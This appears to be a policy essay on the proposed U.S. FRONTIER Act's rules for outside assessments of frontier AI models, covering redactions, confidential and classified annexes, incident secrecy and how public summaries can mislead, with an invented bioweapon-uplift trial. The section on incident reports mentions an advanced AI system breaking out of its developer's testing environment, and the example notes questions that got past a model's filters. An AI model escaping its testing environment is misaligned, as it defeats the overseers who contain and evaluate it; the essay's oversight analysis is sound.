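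The strictest rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed outside assessor and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the assessor's report.

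The public copy could also "omit information included in a confidential annex". It would have to describe any omitted material and explain the omission, so readers would at least know that the annex existed.

The developer, not the assessor, would write the summary. The bill forbids developers to "convey a false impression" about the subjects they must cover in their own reports on new models, but this ban doesn't apply to their summaries of outside assessments. A careful reader could check the summary against the redacted report, but most journalists and legislators would probably read only the summary, as most members of Congress apparently did with the Iraq estimate.

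Under the bill, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report in private. Members of the public couldn't ask for a review. The clause mentions only redactions, so it's unclear whether an official could challenge the decision to put something in the annex. It applies only to assessors' reports, so it wouldn't cover passages that developers cut from their own.

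The same Under Secretary would have several jobs that could conflict. According to a summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official. An Under Secretary who had licensed a poor assessor, or had ignored a warning in an annex, might not want the public to read about it. The bill would also exempt assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests, without the usual chance for a judge to consider whether a particular passage needs protection.

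The bill would keep most incident reports secret too. At the bill's launch, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Houchin called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, a developer would report such an escape confidentially to the Under Secretary. From 2028, Congress and the President would get a yearly report on such incidents that was "anonymized and aggregated", so a reader might learn, for example, that four escapes had occurred but not which companies were responsible.

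Classified annexes appear in only one part of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have three days to notify four congressional committees. The notice would be unclassified as far as possible "but may include a classified annex". An annex is reasonable here, since the evidence might come from intelligence sources. However, the notice would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, whose staff may have less practice with such material than those of the intelligence committees. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish the provisional orders, which could suspend a model for up to 45 days.

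The bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. It would probably displace much of the state legislation, though lawyers could argue about what counts as "new". A similar ban in the June draft would have expired after three years, but the July version has no end date.

### What an annex could add

The best argument for an annex is that developers would disclose more. METR's reviews showed that Anthropic would privately tell an outsider things that even its full report left out. A developer that must either publish a weakness or omit it will often omit it, perhaps for good reasons, whereas an annex would let it disclose the weakness without publishing it. This only works if the law requires developers to include certain material. Otherwise a company with something to hide can keep it out of both the annex and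 the public version, or move passages it would have published into the annex.

Some details are also too dangerous to publish. If a tester finds a series of questions that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, other testers and the responsible officials need to see them, but publishing them would mostly help people who want to use them. The same is true of an unrepaired flaw that a model has found in widely used software.

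Officials also need evidence before they can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to set out the facts behind a final order to suspend a model, and the developer could challenge that order in court. A vague public report would be little use there, but a classified annex with test results and transcripts could show whether the danger was real. It could also protect a developer from a suspension based on rumour.

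All three arguments support giving secret evidence to someone outside the company, but they don't require classification. A confidential annex would work nearly as well for a developer's own tests, and more people could read it. The clearest example is state attorneys general, who are useful overseers because they don't work for the President and many belong to the other party. The bill doesn't make clear whether they would receive full or redacted reports, but it could easily give them a confidential annex. They could read a classified annex only if the federal government cleared them.

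### Who an annex would shut out

Independent scientists would lose the most. An outside biologist might notice that a test used the wrong kind of cells, or a statistician might notice that it had too few participants. Cleared reviewers might notice these flaws too, but there are far fewer of them, and they have less reason to check one another's work in public.

Foreign governments would also know less about models that people in their countries use. Companies already send confidential reports to the EU's AI Office. If the United States classified part of a model's test results, the developer couldn't lawfully include that part in its European report without American permission. The Commission might then have to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell when it hadn't seen the most serious evidence against it.

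People who have been harmed may need the information too. Project 112 was a series of Defense Department tests in the 1960s and 1970s that examined how vulnerable American forces were to chemical and biological weapons. In 2002, Congress had to order the department to plan the declassification of any records that mattered for participants' health care. The department issued its final report the following year, decades after the tests. Someone injured with the help of an AI model could face a similar problem if the proof that the developer knew about the danger was in a classified annex.

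A classified annex could also discourage the developer's staff from speaking out. The June draft would have banned AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law, and would have entitled employees who were punished to reinstatement and double back pay. The July bill has no such section. It gives the public a confidential way to report incidents, but an employee who used it would have to rely on other laws for protection. A classified annex would make this worse, because an employee who thought the public summary was misleading might commit a crime by explaining why.

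The remaining problem is who writes the public text. CIA officials wrote both the Iraq white paper and the classified text it came from, and an AI developer would be in the same position if it wrote both a report and its annex. Giving the job to an agency wouldn't necessarily help, because an agency that has approved a model, or relies on it for its own work, has reasons to want a reassuring summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could postpone its public report on a model it had supplied confidentially for security or national security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary.

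### When the overseers write the public version

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation offers an alternative. The committee's staff wrote both the full study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, and its executive summary of about 500 pages, so the CIA had no say over the main conclusions of a report about its own conduct.

The CIA had a say over which words the public could read in the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the agency's detention and interrogation program. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee voted to request declassification of part of the study. The White House put the CIA in charge of the initial review. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, complained in August 2014 that the proposed cuts removed important facts, and the committee and the administration argued for months before the summary came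 out that December. The full study is still secret.

The committee's summary was far more critical of the CIA than anything the agency would have written, so it matters who writes the summary. But the agency could still delay publication and press for cuts, and an AI assessor would have less power to resist than the committee did, because it depends on developers for business. The assessor would need a rule that let the developer propose redactions but gave someone else the final decision, with a deadline.

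### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people without scientific training to make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 volunteers and asks them to carry out a harmless version of a procedure needed to grow a dangerous virus. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. In the group with the model, 12 of 30 succeed, compared with 6 of 30 in the other group.

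The success rates are 40 and 20 percent, a difference of 20 percentage points. With so few volunteers, chance could account for much of the difference. Its standard error is about 11.5 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual test.

The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if a model raises success by 15 points or more. The estimate is 5 points above that threshold, or a little under half a standard error. If the testers had no strong expectations beforehand, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true effect is over the threshold. American intelligence agencies would call this "likely", though confidence should be low because the evidence is one small trial. The outside assessor thinks the real effect is larger, because the volunteers had only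 one day to learn to use the model.

| | Annex | Misleading public version | Faithful public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Full data, including the steps where the model helped | No statistically significant increase in success | 40 percent succeeded with the model and 20 percent without; the true effect could be anything from none to about 43 points |
| Conclusion | Likely over the threshold | Extra safeguards added as a precaution | Likely over the threshold, so extra safeguards added |
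| Confidence | Low, because of the small trial | Not mentioned | Low, for the same reason |
| Dissent | Assessor thinks the effect is larger | Not mentioned | Assessor's view and reason |
| Omissions | None | Some details removed for security | Three items removed for public safety: the procedure, the steps where the model helped, and questions that got past its filters |

Every statement in the misleading version is true, but a reader would think the test had found no danger, when the developer had concluded that the danger was probably serious enough to trigger its own policy. A ban on false statements wouldn't cover this, but the FRONTIER Act's ban on conveying a false impression might, if the passage was in the developer's own report on the model. The developer could reply that it had described the statistics correctly and in good faith, a defence the bill allows if the statement was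 reasonable.

The faithful version reveals almost nothing about how to grow the virus. But a would-be attacker would learn from it that the model may be worth trying, which is a real drawback if the safeguards aren't ready. In that case, the developer could reasonably delay the report for a few weeks. It would have less excuse if it was already selling the model, because customers and officials would be relying on the public version in the meantime.

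### What a faithful pair of texts needs

The example suggests six conditions. Existing rules cover most of them in some form, but no single rule covers them all.

| Condition | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion in both texts | FRONTIER Act's ban on false impressions; a similar ban in SB 53 on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The FRONTIER Act's ban doesn't cover a developer's summary of an outside assessment |
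| Confidence stated | US intelligence agencies' analytic standards | None of the AI rules compared above requires it in the public text |
| Dissent shown | Alternative views in National Intelligence Estimates | The FRONTIER Act would reveal an assessor's objections but not disputes among the developer's staff |
| Omissions counted and explained | FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and Anthropic's policy | Reasons, but no clear duty to say how much is missing |
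| Independent reader of both texts | FRONTIER Act's assessors; Illinois audits from 2028; Anthropic's external reviews | Developers pay or choose the reader, or can change the policy |
| Release date | Executive Order 13526 | No equivalent for company secrets |

The independent reader matters most, because nobody else can check the first three conditions. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the assessor to certify that the full report is "accurate and does not omit any material information". A short amendment could require a second certificate for the public version, stating whether someone who read only that version would reach the same main conclusions as a reader of the full report. METR's four criteria for judging redactions would be a good basis for this second certificate.

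Assessors would still have a reason to be lenient with the companies that hire them. The bill would let the Under Secretary revoke the licence of an assessor that lost its independence, and would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the industry's assessors were independent enough. These safeguards are useful but would probably catch a bad assessor only after several reports. Letting a public body choose the assessor and charge the developer would remove more of the conflict of interest.

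It would be easy to require developers to list each omission with its approximate length, the reason for removing it and whether it affected a conclusion, much as SIGAR did for the Afghan data. Congress made a similar demand when it ordered a review of the documents captured in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and required a justification for whatever stayed classified.

None of the AI rules sets a date for publishing redacted information. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep it for at least five years but not to publish it afterwards, so a developer could lawfully delete it once the five years were over. Many of these secrets will lose their value much sooner, for example once the developer has withdrawn the model or fixed the flaw they describe. A better rule would require the assessor to set a review date for each omission when the report comes out, and require the developer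 to publish the omitted passage on that date unless it could give a new reason not to.
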